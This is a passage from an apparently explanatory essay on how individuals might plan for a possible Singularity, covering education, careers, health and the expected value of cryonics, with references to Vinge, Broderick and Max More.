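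For a student, taking a year's leave is often better than dropping out, because she can go back. She can also watch for signs that the Singularity is coming. Vinge suggested in 1998 that one sign would be lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving from one industry to another. This would give fair warning of a gradual change, but a sudden one might happen before the unemployment figures were available.

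The choice of occupation also depends on which case occurs. According to the column in The Straits Times, people who do what AI can't, such as caring for the old, will probably earn more if AI transforms the economy. A nurse would therefore do reasonably well if progress were slow or if machines took over office work first. She would have less protection if good robots soon followed.

### Health and cryonics

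Looking after one's health is about as robust as a personal plan can be. It is worthwhile without a Singularity, and more so if a gradual one brings much better medicine to everybody still alive. Broderick told the 1998 commentators that their lives might be far longer than they expected. A smoker who doesn't quit because he is counting on future medicine can't reverse that choice if the medicine comes ten years late.

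Cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive the person, is much more specialised. Many Extropians were interested in it, and Max More later ran Alcor, one of the best-known cryonics organisations. It helps only someone who dies before the necessary technology exists, whose brain keeps enough of its structure, and who stays frozen until somebody is able and willing to revive them.

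Cryonics is less valuable to a healthy person who firmly believes that the Singularity is near. Suppose that a 40-year-old has a 1% chance of dying within five years and a 40% chance of dying within forty, and that preservation would lead to revival one time in ten. Signing up adds 0.1 of a percentage point to her chance of being alive afterwards if the technology arrives in five years, and 4 points if it takes forty. The case for signing up could be much stronger for someone who is already dying, even if the technology is only five years away.

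A frozen person's chance of revival also depends on the number of powers. If there are several, the person needs only one that is willing to pay for the revival and can get access to the body, but if there is only one, revival depends on whether that power cares about people who died before it existed.
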